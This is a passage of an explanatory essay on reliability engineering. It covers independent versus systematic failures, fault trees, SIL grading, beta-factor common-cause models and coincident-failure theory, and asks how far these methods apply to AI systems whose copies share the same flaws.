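# The assumption of independent random failures in reliability engineering, and the systematic failures of AI systems

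## Random failures, systematic failures and independence

Reliability engineers estimate how often equipment will fail and design it so that one failure does little harm. Much of their mathematics developed around machines that wear out. For example, the bearings and seals of two pumps of the same make in a cooling circuit wear at slightly different speeds. One pump may fail in its sixth year and the other in its ninth, so while mechanics repair one, the other usually keeps running. But if two computers run the same program and receive an input that the programmer handled wrongly, both return the same wrong answer at the same moment. The second computer helps if the first breaks down, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in the program.

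Engineers have built several forecasting methods on the assumption that parts fail randomly and independently. Probabilistic risk assessment calculates accident frequencies from the failure probabilities of parts, reliability allocation divides a permitted failure rate among parts, and safety integrity levels grade protective functions by how often they are allowed to fail. All three combine failure rates, often by multiplication. How far this arithmetic applies to AI systems, whose copies all have the same faults, depends first on the type of failure being counted.

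### Two kinds of failure

The usual vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic and programmable systems, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) last revised in 2010. Ladkin's *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, sets out the two relevant clauses with their notes. A random hardware failure is one "occurring at a random time" that results from "one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware", such as wear or corrosion. A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and it can be eliminated only by changing something such as the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, defines the term in identical wording.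 ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the car industry's adaptation of the standard, keeps both categories.

The notes explain why the distinction matters when calculating failure rates. A machine has many components, which degrade at different speeds and differ slightly from the time they are made. Nobody can predict when a particular machine will fail, but the failure rate across a large number of them is steady enough to predict. Systematic failures, according to the standard, cannot be given accurate statistical figures because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. A repair that only restores the original condition usually leaves the cause of a systematic failure in place, and an engineer can induce the failure by simulating that cause.

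Hardware can also fail systematically. If the pump's designer chose a seal that swells in the coolant, both pumps will leak within weeks of each other, and so will any new seals of the same material. An AI system can likewise fail systematically because of a gap or an error in its training data, although the 2010 edition's examples cover only human error in specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation and software. A draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for AI, and The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects publication in early 2027.

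Definitions of random and systematic failure differ in marginal cases. Ladkin pointed out that "random" here means that the equipment breaks, which is not how statisticians use the word, and that every other failure of a safety system counts as systematic. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a reply in the same thread, thought the first definition incomplete and raised the case of stray photons that flip a bit in a computer's memory. Nothing in the chip has decayed, yet it would be odd to blame the design. In the drilling industry, IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* counts the slips of a tired or inattentive operator as random failures. Every version still classes a worn bearing as a random failure and a wrong line of code as a systematic one.

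### Failure rates and the constant-rate model

The failure rate, which engineers write as λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time among items that are still working. If a company's pumps have run for two million hours in all and failed 20 times, the estimate is 20 / 2,000,000, or one failure per 100,000 hours.

The simplest model assumes that this rate never changes. Let R(t) be the probability that a pump is still working after t hours. In the next short interval dt a surviving pump fails with probability λ·dt, so R falls by λ·R·dt. The only function that starts at 1 and shrinks in this way is

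R(t) = exp(−λt).

For the pump above, R over a year (8,760 hours) is exp(−0.0876), or about 0.916, so roughly one pump in twelve fails within the year. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its statistics handbook that this exponential distribution is the only one with a constant failure rate, and that its mean time to failure is 1/λ. For this pump, that is 100,000 hours, or a little over eleven years. Only about 37% of pumps last that long, because R at that point is exp(−1).

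A constant failure rate is memoryless, meaning that a pump that has run for ten years is exactly as likely to survive the next month as a new one. Real pumps do not behave this way. Minitab, a maker of statistical software, warns in *Uses of the exponential distribution to model reliability data* against using the exponential model, which assumes a constant rate, for parts that will show fatigue, corrosion or wear within their expected life, such as ball bearings. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, confine the constant rate to a component's useful life, after the early burn-in failures and before wear-out. A plot of failure rate against age therefore looks like a bathtub, and the exponential model describes its flat bottom. The approximation is reasonable for bearings if the operator replaces them before wear-out begins.

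Engineers can calculate a system's reliability from the reliability R of each part. Parts are in series when the system needs all of them, as a cooling line needs its pump, motor and valve. The probability that all three survive is R₁ × R₂ × R₃. For constant failure rates, this equals exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)t), so the rates add. Parts are in parallel when the system needs only one of them. With two pumps in parallel, the circuit loses cooling only if both fail. If nobody repairs the first pump to fail, the probability of losing both within a year is about 0.084 × 0.084, or 0.007 (about 1 in 140), compared with about 1 in 12 for a single pump.

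Both products assume independence, meaning that the failure of one part does not change the probability that another fails. This assumption is far more dangerous for parallel systems than for series systems. If failures tend to occur together, a series system is somewhat more reliable than the product predicts, because the failures are concentrated on fewer occasions. A parallel system fails more often than predicted, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

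### What independence buys

Consider a shutdown system with two channels, either of which can stop a reactor or a press. Each occasion on which the system has to act is a demand. Suppose each channel fails on one demand in 1,000. The probability that both fail is always

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If the channels fail independently, P(B given A) is still 1/1,000, so the pair fails once in 1,000,000 demands. The pair is much more reliable than either channel, and the engineer needs only enough data to establish the figure of 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that one in ten of channel A's failures has a cause that also disables channel B. The pair then fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. If both channels run the same faulty program on the same readings, and the fault accounts for all their failures, P(B given A) is 1. The pair then fails once in 1,000 demands, so the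 second channel adds no reliability.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered it reasonable to assume that physical hardware faults are independent when the redundant units have separate chassis, separate power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. This argument depends on the separation, which can fail. ISO's vocabulary for road vehicles includes an example in which a car's computer compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors drift in the same direction and the difference stays below 5 °C, the computer doesn't detect the fault. Similarly, two processors that check each other cycle by cycle can't detect an error that both make in exactly the same way. These are common-cause failures, in which one event or root cause disables several items.

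Butler and Finelli also calculated how much the assumption of independence matters when the redundant items are programs. Three versions of a control program run once a second, and a voter takes the majority answer. If each version errs independently with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per run, two or more err together with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 × 10⁻¹². Over an hour of 3,600 runs, the probability of failure is about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸. Without independence, they wrote, the hourly figure could be anywhere from 0 to about 10⁻². The upper limit is nearer 0.005, because each failure of the vote requires at least two wrong answers. Three identical copies of one program would give 0.0036, the same as a single copy. An engineer cannot tell from the separate records of the three versions where in this range the system lies, and the top of the range is more than five orders of magnitude above the independent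 estimate.

### How a fixed program can have a failure probability

It may seem odd to give a program a failure probability at all. As Butler and Finelli observed, software does not wear out, its faults are there from the first day, and taken on its own it is simply correct or incorrect. What is random is the stream of inputs. Write f(x) = 1 if the program fails on input x and f(x) = 0 if it does not, and let Q(x) be the probability that x comes up in use. The probability of failure on the next input is then

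p = Σ Q(x) f(x),

with the sum over all possible inputs. The program fixes f. The distribution Q is the operational profile: the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in use.

If each input is drawn independently from the profile, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli showed that, with K inputs per hour and a small p, the probability of failure within t hours is very nearly 1 − exp(−Kpt), so the program behaves as if it had a constant failure rate of Kp, like the pump. A controller that takes ten inputs a second and fails on one in a billion has a failure rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, somewhat higher than the pump's.

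The resemblance is real, but λ now depends on both the program and its surroundings. A fault might cause a failure only when two valves close within the same tenth of a second. That might happen once in ten million control cycles in one plant and once in 100,000 in another with different pipework. The second plant's failure rate would then be a hundred times higher, even though both plants run the same code.

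Ladkin (2015) examined the conditions for this kind of calculation in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. The inputs in the operating record must have the same distribution as the inputs in future use, someone must have noticed and logged every failure, and each trial must start with nothing carried over from the last. His examples show how easily the first condition can fail. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of input values switches that mode on. If that combination never occurs in the old records but occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two input distributions otherwise match. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly after the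 assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

A system can meet the requirement of a fresh start by regularly returning to its initial state. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, may monitor its readings for a short period, act or not act, and then reset. Each episode counts as one trial, and its whole sequence of readings as one input. For an operating system that runs for months, the whole run from start-up to shutdown would have to count as a single input, and Ladkin thought it very unlikely that any such sequence would ever repeat exactly. So many failure-free hours on an operating system may be weak evidence about the next application, while a shorter record on a protection system can be good evidence.

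### What a trained model is

A trained model is a program whose behaviour developers fit to data rather than specify rule by rule. In the most common kind, the neural network, they start with a formula that contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. They run it on examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so nobody can read through the rules to find a wrong one, and the developers may not know on which inputs the fit is poor. When training ends, they copy the weights to every server, phone or car that will run the model, so every copy has the same weak spots.

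Language models add another source of randomness. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the surrounding software usually draws one at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. In the formula above, q(x), the probability of a wrong answer to the input x, then replaces f(x), which was always 0 or 1.

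Errors that are random in this way need not be independent. Suppose a model errs on one request in 1,000 overall, and an operator sends every request to two copies as a check. If the risk is spread evenly, so that q(x) is 0.001 for every request, both copies err together once in 1,000,000 requests, as with the two channels. Suppose instead that one request in 500 is hard, and that the model gets half of the hard requests wrong and never errs on the rest. The overall error rate is still one in 1,000, but both copies err on a quarter of the hard requests. That is one request in 2,000, or 500 times as often as if the errors were independent. The draws are still random, but the errors are concentrated on the hard requests.

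Khlaaf (2023) argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that safety techniques from hardware engineering do not suit AI, because they assume that parts fail randomly, whereas software fails systematically. One of Khlaaf's examples is the race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. It may occur in one run in a thousand and appear random, but a design error causes it and only a redesign removes it. Khlaaf also gave the non-deterministic behaviour of machine-learning models as a reason why hardware methods fail. This is less convincing, because sampling is the one part of a model's behaviour that follows known probabilities. A stronger objection is that developers cannot tell from an average failure rate, even a correct one, which flaw to fix.

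### Systematic, deterministic, correlated

"Systematic", "deterministic" and "correlated" mean different things, though people often use them as if each implied the others. "Systematic" describes the cause of a failure, which is a flaw in a specification, design, program or data set. "Deterministic" describes behaviour in which the same input and starting state always give the same output. "Correlated" describes failures of two or more items, where the failure of one changes the probability that another fails.

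Whether a failure is systematic doesn't determine whether it is repeatable or independent of other failures. A race condition is systematic, yet the program may pass the same test 999 times before it fails. Two pumps in a hot, damp room corrode faster than expected from the records. Each fails through physical decay at an unpredictable time, so the failures are random in the standard's sense, but they are correlated because the pumps share the same conditions. Two programs written by different teams might each contain one deterministic fault and never fail on the same input. They would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent, but in most experiments, separately written programs have failed together more often than independence would predict.

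The correlation between failures also depends on the inputs the items receive. If a thousand copies of one program serve a thousand customers with unrelated requests, their failures are scattered through the day, much as the failures of a thousand pumps would be. An engineer with only the log of failure times might well find that a constant failure rate fits it. But if the program cannot handle a particular date, all the copies fail together when that date begins at midnight.

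## What risk assessment, reliability allocation and safety integrity levels assume

Engineers developed most of their methods for forecasting failures on military and nuclear projects between the 1940s and the 1970s. They had failure records for individual parts but few or none for whole missiles or reactors, so they calculated the reliability of the whole system from the reliability of its parts. This required assumptions about how parts fail, which were mostly sensible for the equipment of the time.

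### From missile parts to reactors

Engineers often call the multiplication rule for parts in series Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on the German V-1 flying bomb. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, write that the first ten V-1s all failed despite careful work and high-quality parts, and that Lusser quickly derived the rule after the developers called him in as a consultant. An online biography, normandy1944.info's *Robert Lusser*, instead dates the law to after the war, when Lusser was working on missiles in the United States.

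In *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Carhart (1952) applied the rule to missiles. A missile with 50 parts in series, each working 99% of the time, works only 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). With 300 such parts, it works 5% of the time. Carhart also multiplied failure probabilities for parallel parts. If a guidance system fails one time in four and a second one takes over when it does, both fail 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time, and reliability rises from 75% to 94%. Carhart noted that the switching device must be reliable, but did not mention that one cause might disable both guidance systems.

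Much of the early data came from vacuum tubes, the glass valves that amplified and switched signals before transistors. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* reports that 60% to 75% of radio tubes in wartime communications equipment were failing, and Carhart cited an estimate that only about a third of the US Navy's shipboard electronics worked properly. In 1947, Aeronautical Radio, Inc. (ARINC) and Cornell University studied failures among more than 100,000 tubes. The US Department of Defense formed a committee on the problem in 1950 and made it permanent two years later as the Advisory Group on the Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE). *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* (Saleh and Marais, 2006) treats the vacuum tube as the catalyst for the discipline and AGREE's 1957 report as its foundation.

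Fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, were first developed for the Minuteman nuclear missile. According to Ericson's (1999) slides on the method's history, H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised it around 1961 to evaluate the missile's launch control system. Boeing, which then applied the method to the whole missile, gives the year as 1962. A later Minuteman contract required fault trees that would give the probability of an inadvertent launch, which engineers could not estimate by waiting for such launches to happen.

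In the 1970s, a commission under Norman Rasmussen applied this kind of analysis to American nuclear power plants. Høyland and Rausand write that its report, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, was, "despite its weaknesses", the first serious safety analysis of such a complicated system. Not every industry adopted such analysis immediately. The foreword to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) lists probabilistic risk assessment among the methods that the agency still aimed to add.

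### Why the assumptions were reasonable

Suppose a radio network has 1,000 sockets for one type of tube, runs all year, and loses one tube per 10,000 tube-hours of operation. In a year the tubes run for a total of 8.76 million hours and about 876 of them fail. The random variation in such a count is roughly its square root, or about 30, so the operator knows the failure rate to within about 3%. The tubes come from the same production line and do the same job in every set, so next year's failure rate will probably be close to this year's.

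The constant failure rate also had some justification. Engelhardt's *Reliability estimation applications* gives the example of an electronic component that does not wear out but fails from a random shock, such as a power surge, whose timing does not depend on the component's age. Davis and Howard (1948) built simple models of such chance failures in *Examination of some models of failure of equipment during operation*. Davis's *An Analysis of Some Failure Data* (1952) compared records of machine and human failures with the exponential and normal distributions.

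Tubes wear out, but a large set of them can still fail at a steady rate. If technicians replace each tube when it fails, a set with several hundred tubes eventually contains tubes of every age. Some are near the end of their lives in any week, so failures occur about as often in one month as in another. This doesn't apply to a new set whose tubes all started on the same day, because many of them will wear out at around the same time.

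Constant rates also made the arithmetic manageable. PTC's *Constant Failure Rate*, part of a software manual, points out that the exponential distribution needs only one number per part. If the parts of a series system wear out, their rates still add, but each rate depends on the part's age, so the engineer must track every replacement. The Radio Corporation of America published formulas for estimating component failure rates in a report, TR-1100. According to an appendix to a National Academies report, TR-1100 was the predecessor of MIL-HDBK-217, the handbook that became the mandatory basis for such predictions. An engineer could look up a rate for each part, adjust it for conditions such as temperature, and add the results by hand.

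Some reliability engineers think the constant failure rate stayed in use too long because it is convenient. ReliaSoft's *Limitations of the Exponential Distribution for Reliability Analysis* attributes this partly to reliance on old prediction techniques that do not use life data from the actual product. The criticism concerns ordinary hardware, so the constant rate was already a rough approximation before anyone applied it to software.

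### Probabilistic risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts with a list of initiating events, such as a pipe leak or a loss of mains power, and an estimate of how often each occurs. For each event, analysts draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each protective system works. They then use fault trees to calculate the probability that each system fails.

Take a plant with a backup cooling circuit that must start when the main circuit leaks. The backup needs a valve to open and at least one of two pumps to run, and both pumps draw on the same power supply. The analyst writes the failure of backup cooling at the top of the tree and works downwards. Cooling fails if the valve stays shut (V) or if neither pump delivers water. The first pump delivers nothing if it breaks down (P₁) or the power supply fails (E), and the second delivers nothing if it breaks down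 (P₂) or the power supply fails (E). If "+" stands for "or" and multiplication for "and", the top event T is

T = V + (P₁ + E)(P₂ + E).

Multiplying out the brackets gives P₁P₂ + P₁E + EP₂ + EE. The last term is simply E. If the power supply's failure is enough by itself, it makes no difference whether a pump has also broken down, so the two middle terms drop out and

T = V + E + P₁P₂.

Each remaining term is a minimal cut set, meaning a set of failures that together cause the top event and that would no longer cause it if any one of them were absent. Suppose that on a given demand the valve sticks with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴, the power supply fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and each pump breaks down with probability 10⁻². The analyst multiplies within each cut set and adds the results:

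2 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ + (10⁻² × 10⁻²) = 4 × 10⁻⁴.

Adding the probabilities slightly overcounts cases in which two cut sets occur together, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are this small. If the main circuit leaks once in 20 years, the plant loses all cooling 0.05 × 4 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 50,000 years. No plant has run for that long, so the figure is calculated from records of leaks and of failures in valves, pumps and power supplies, all of which happen often enough to count.

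The tree correctly handles the shared power supply. An analyst who multiplied the two pump branches without first expanding them would get (1.01 × 10⁻²)², or about 1.02 × 10⁻⁴, for the loss of both pumps, which is about half the correct figure. But the tree can include only the shared causes that somebody has thought of. If, before one demand in 2,000, a technician had filled both pumps with the wrong oil so that neither would run, the probability of losing cooling would be about 9 × 10⁻⁴. This is more than twice the calculated value, and the failure records of single pumps would not reveal the error.

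The independence assumption matters even more for longer cut sets. One of Ericson's examples is a cut set of four events with a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in six million. Four independent events, each with a probability of about 1 in 50, would give this figure. If a single cause produced all four events, the probability of all four occurring would be about 1 in 50.

### Reliability allocation

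The simplest way to divide a permitted failure rate among parts is equal apportionment. If a system has n parts in series and a permitted rate of λ\*, each part may fail at a rate of λ\*/n. Equivalently, each part's reliability must be at least the nth root of the system's target reliability. Carhart did such a calculation for missiles, using the 5% abort rate generally accepted for piloted aircraft. If the missile has five major components, each may fail about 1% of the time, or about 0.1% if it has 50 smaller ones.

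Equal shares ignore the fact that some parts are harder to make reliable than others. In the ARINC method, which has the name of the company that studied the tubes, each part's share follows its recorded failure rate. If part i has a recorded rate λᵢ, its weight and its permitted rate are

wᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) and λᵢ\* = wᵢ × λ\*.

Suppose a cooling system works only if its sensor, motor and pump all work, and it is allowed to fail at most 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or ten times per million hours. All rates in the table are per million hours.

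| Part | Recorded rate | Weight | ARINC share | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Motor | 6 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Pump | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Total | 20 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The recorded rates add up to twice the permitted rate, so under the ARINC method each supplier must halve its part's failure rate. With equal shares, the sensor's failure rate must fall by a sixth and the pump's by two-thirds. Neither formula shows that a supplier can meet the target. Both assume constant failure rates and parts in series, and the ARINC weights become less accurate the more the new service differs from the old.

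A learned component's share is hard to determine. Suppose the designer replaces the sensor with a camera and a trained model that recognises overheating from images. In tests the model fails once per million hours in clear daylight and 90 times per million hours at night in steam. If the engineer uses the daylight record, the weights are 1/17, 6/17 and 10/17, and the model's share is about 0.6 failures per million hours. With the night record, its share is about 8.5, and the pump must achieve 0.94, less than a tenth of its recorded rate. If one test hour in ten is at night, the model's average rate is 9.9 and its share is about 3.8. The result depends mostly on when the testers chose to run the camera, and the ARINC method gives the model a larger share the worse it performs.

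Equal apportionment would give the model 3.33 regardless of its test results. This removes the perverse incentive, but the engineer would still need evidence that the model meets the target in use. A share for a learned component is therefore of little use without a stated operational profile and some way of keeping the system within it. If neither is available, the cautious choice is to give the model no credit. Here the designer would keep the old sensor, let it shut the plant down whatever the model's output, and calculate the risk as if the model always failed.

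### Safety integrity levels

A safety function is a specific protective action, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel passes a limit. IEC 61508 grades these functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. Each level has a target range, which includes its lower limit but not its upper one. The range applies to the average probability of dangerous failure on demand if the function has to act no more than once a year, and to the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more often or continuously.

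| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A valve that rarely has to close can stick without anyone noticing until the next test or emergency. If it sticks at a constant rate λ and technicians test it every τ hours, the probability that it is stuck rises from 0 just after a test to nearly λτ just before the next, with an average of λτ/2. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test once a year, the average is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³, which lies in the SIL 2 band. A full calculation adds the corresponding figures for the sensor and the controller.

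These figures cover random hardware failures. Ladkin notes that the standard makes no such explicit numerical requirement for software, because it classes software failures as systematic. For these, it lists development methods, some recommended and others highly recommended, which become more demanding as the SIL rises. They include specification reviews, coding rules, structured testing and, at the highest SIL, mathematical proofs about the program. Developers must justify leaving out a highly recommended method.

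Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find this division odd. The standard defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions satisfactorily, and a safety function that runs on software can't succeed if the software fails. The software therefore has a numerical requirement even if nobody writes it down. If a SIL 3 function must fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and its hardware fails on six in 10,000, the software may fail on at most about four in 10,000. The standard does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets this limit. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which a developer had adequately done so, although they thought it should be routine.

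The standard can reasonably be defended. A requirement that nobody can verify may only encourage people to invent figures, and Ladkin and Littlewood report hearing from assessors that a sizeable number of developers want to do something like this, by entering their operating hours and reading off a SIL. Careful development also does remove faults. But no formula converts a list of completed reviews into a probability of failure, so "SIL 3" means a calculated frequency for hardware and a way of working for software. Many of the methods also assume a written specification and a program that engineers can read. A trained model has neither in the usual sense, so several groups have written separate standards for machine learning.

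### Four assumptions

PRA, allocation and the SIL calculations all depend to some extent on the same four assumptions:

1. Parts fail independently, except where the analyst has included a shared cause.
2. Each part's failure rate is constant over the period of the forecast.
3. Future use resembles the use in which people recorded the failures.
4. The list of failure modes is complete.

Errors in these assumptions have different effects. Dependence between failures mainly hurts redundant systems. A changing failure rate makes a forecast too high in some years and too low in others. An unrepresentative record can make an estimate too high or too low. German crews achieved a reliability of 75% or 80% with the V-2 rocket in combat, according to Carhart, but only 32 of the 68 (47%) that American crews later fired in tests succeeded. An incomplete list of failure modes always makes a risk assessment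 too optimistic, because the total leaves out the risk from the missing modes. For example, about half of the V-2s that launched successfully during development broke up in the air because of an aerodynamic flaw, which would not have appeared in any table of part failure rates.

For software, the second assumption largely reduces to the third, because the failure rate of an unchanged program varies only with its inputs. If the developer retrains or updates the model, the inputs on which it fails also change, so the old record describes a different program.

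### Common-cause failures and the beta factor

Practitioners knew that failures could be dependent, but they assumed that most were independent and that they could estimate the rest. The textbook chapter *Common-Cause Failures* traces the treatment of these failures in nuclear risk analysis to the early 1970s, including the Reactor Safety Study. Aviation has also paid them close attention, and the Norwegian offshore industry has studied them since the mid-1980s. The chapter opens with a 1987 remark from Apostolakis and Moieni that such analysis is "an integral part of any PSA" (another name for PRA).

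Rausand's lecture slides *Common Cause Failures* divide a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items were vulnerable to the same cause. To find coupling factors, an analyst looks for what the items have in common, such as their design, maintenance staff, procedures, location or software. In one of Rausand's examples, two pressure sensors can fail separately, but they can also fail together if solids plug their shared pipe connection or someone calibrates both wrongly. The analyst can draw each of these shared causes as a separate event in the fault tree, as with the power supply for the pumps.

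Other shared causes are too numerous or obscure to draw separately. For these, engineers most often use the beta-factor model, which divides the failure rate of each item into an independent part and a common-cause part:

λ = λ_I + λ_C, with β = λ_C / λ.

β is the fraction of an item's failures that come from a shared cause and disable all the redundant items. Equivalently, given that one item has failed, β is the probability that a shared cause was responsible. With a failure probability p per demand, a redundant pair fails with probability of about

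((1 − β)p)² + βp.

For p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.05, the first term is 9 × 10⁻⁷ and the second is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The pair fails about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, about fifty times the 10⁻⁶ that independence would give, and nearly all of this risk comes from shared causes. A third channel would reduce the total only from 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, because the term βp does not depend on the number of channels.

In IEC 61508, an engineer can estimate β from a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, differences in technology, staff training, and temperature and humidity control. Rausand gives the resulting range as 0.5% to 5% for the computers that make the decision, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

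The answers can change a system's grade. Suppose there are two shut-off valves of the kind described above, either of which can stop the flow, and technicians test both on the same day each year. If they fail independently, the average probability that both are stuck is (λτ)²/3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is in the SIL 4 band. With β = 0.01 the figure is 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, still within SIL 4. With β = 0.05 it is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, so the pair drops to SIL 3. (The standard also sets conditions on the design of the hardware, which may limit the grade further.)

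Real data on common-cause failures are scarce. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses an industry figure of 0.0138 for emergency diesel generators, the share of failure events in a pair that disable both generators. Each such event counts as a failure of both, so this corresponds to a β of about 2.7%. Their historical database contained 52 generator failures, among which one would expect fewer than one joint failure at that share. Bui and colleagues describe the usual estimates as generic and slow to reflect new equipment. They use the term "zero-data problem" for new reactor designs with little or no operating history.

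To get around it, they simulated forty years of fatigue cracks and repairs in a brass coupling on the generators' oil system. The chance of an imperfect repair was the largest source of uncertainty in the result, well ahead of the physics of the cracks. The simulation covered a single part that breaks in a well-understood way, and the researchers note that direct data for validating such models are generally unavailable.

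In the beta-factor model, a shared cause can disable only one item or all of them, so the model can't represent an event that disables two channels of three. Rausand also points out that if an engineer protects the items against shared causes and lowers β accordingly, but leaves λ unchanged, the calculated rate of independent failures rises, which makes no physical sense. Neither weakness matters much if β is small and roughly right.

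For systematic faults in identical software, though, β is close to 1. Take the earlier formula for a program's failure probability, p = Σ Q(x) f(x). If two copies always receive the same input, the probability that both fail is

Σ Q(x) f(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) f(x) = p,

because f(x) is always 0 or 1, and squaring it changes nothing. Every failure of one copy is therefore a failure of the other, and β = 1. PTC's *Product Rule* describes a physical case that comes close to this. If a shock is strong enough to break one of two equally strong items, it will probably break the other, and the pair is then no better than one item.

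In practice, the inputs may differ slightly because redundant computers often have their own sensors, whose readings disagree in the last digit or arrive a few milliseconds apart. A fault triggered only by one exact value or at one exact moment may then affect only one of the computers, which puts β below 1. If the program mishandles every pressure above a certain limit, such small differences seldom prevent the computers from failing together. β approaches 1 as the inputs become more alike or as the range of inputs that triggers the fault widens.

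The checklist's range of 0.5% to 5% for computers is consistent with this because it covers only shared causes of hardware failure. An engineer who uses β = 0.05 for two computers running the same program has allowed for a failed fan in their shared cabinet but not for a mistake in the code. Suppose each computer's hardware fails on one demand in 1,000 and the program fails on one in 10,000. The program then causes about 9% of a single computer's failures. In the redundant pair, hardware causes about 5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per demand and the program still causes 10⁻⁴, so the program causes two-thirds of the pair's failures.

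## What theory says about shared faults and the limits of testing

A second copy of a program gives no protection against a mistake in the code, so a designer might ask a second team to write its own version from the same specification. If the two versions failed independently, the pair would be as good as two separate pumps. According to theoretical work from the 1980s and early 1990s, however, separately built versions tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams never speak to each other, and no practical amount of testing can show that a program, or a pair of programs, meets the strictest safety targets. The proofs treat a program only as something that gets some inputs right and others wrong, so they apply as much to a trained image classifier as to a hand-written controller.

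### Hard inputs and coincident failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a population of programmers, each of whom could have written a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on x. It is also the probability that a version drawn at random from the population fails on x, so θ measures how hard an input is. If Q is the operational profile, as before, a randomly drawn version fails on the next input with probability

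E[θ] = Σ Q(x) θ(x).

Now draw two versions separately. On any one input x, they fail independently, because nobody chose one with the other in mind, and both fail with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The last step follows from the definition of variance, which measures how much θ differs from input to input. If failures were independent overall, the answer would be E[θ]² alone. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Eckhardt and Lee proved that, for any number of separately written versions, the versions fail independently on average only if all inputs are equally hard.

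Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and that no version ever fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 1,000. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or one in 10,000, compared with one in 1,000,000 if their failures were independent. Because only hard inputs cause failures, once one version has failed, the other's chance of failing on the same input is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of hard requests to a language model, with the model's random draws in place of the random choice of programmers.

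In this example, a tenth of each version's failures are joint, as in a beta-factor model with β = 0.1. If the designer adds a third version, all three would fail together on about one in 10,000 inputs under the beta-factor model, but on only 0.01 × 0.1³, or one in 100,000, in this example. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that any single correlation figure could describe the dependence between programs, because the chance of a coincident error varies with the input.

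An input can be hard in this sense without looking difficult. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a program that combines several conditions with a logical OR, as an alarm does when it sounds if any one of several readings is too high. If the program wrongly judges one reading to be too high, the error is hidden while another reading really is too high, because the alarm should be sounding anyway. The error shows only when all the readings are normal. Suppose they are all normal on 1% of inputs, and that two programs each misjudge a reading one time in ten, independently of each other. The visible failures then have the same frequencies as in the example above. Bishop's general result is that the programs fail together about 1/P₀ times as often as they would if their visible failures were independent, where P₀ is the probability that a correct program would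 output "false". He found that some errors are hidden in this way in any calculation that condenses many inputs into fewer outputs. An image classifier is an extreme case, because it condenses many thousands of pixel values into one label.

### Adding more versions

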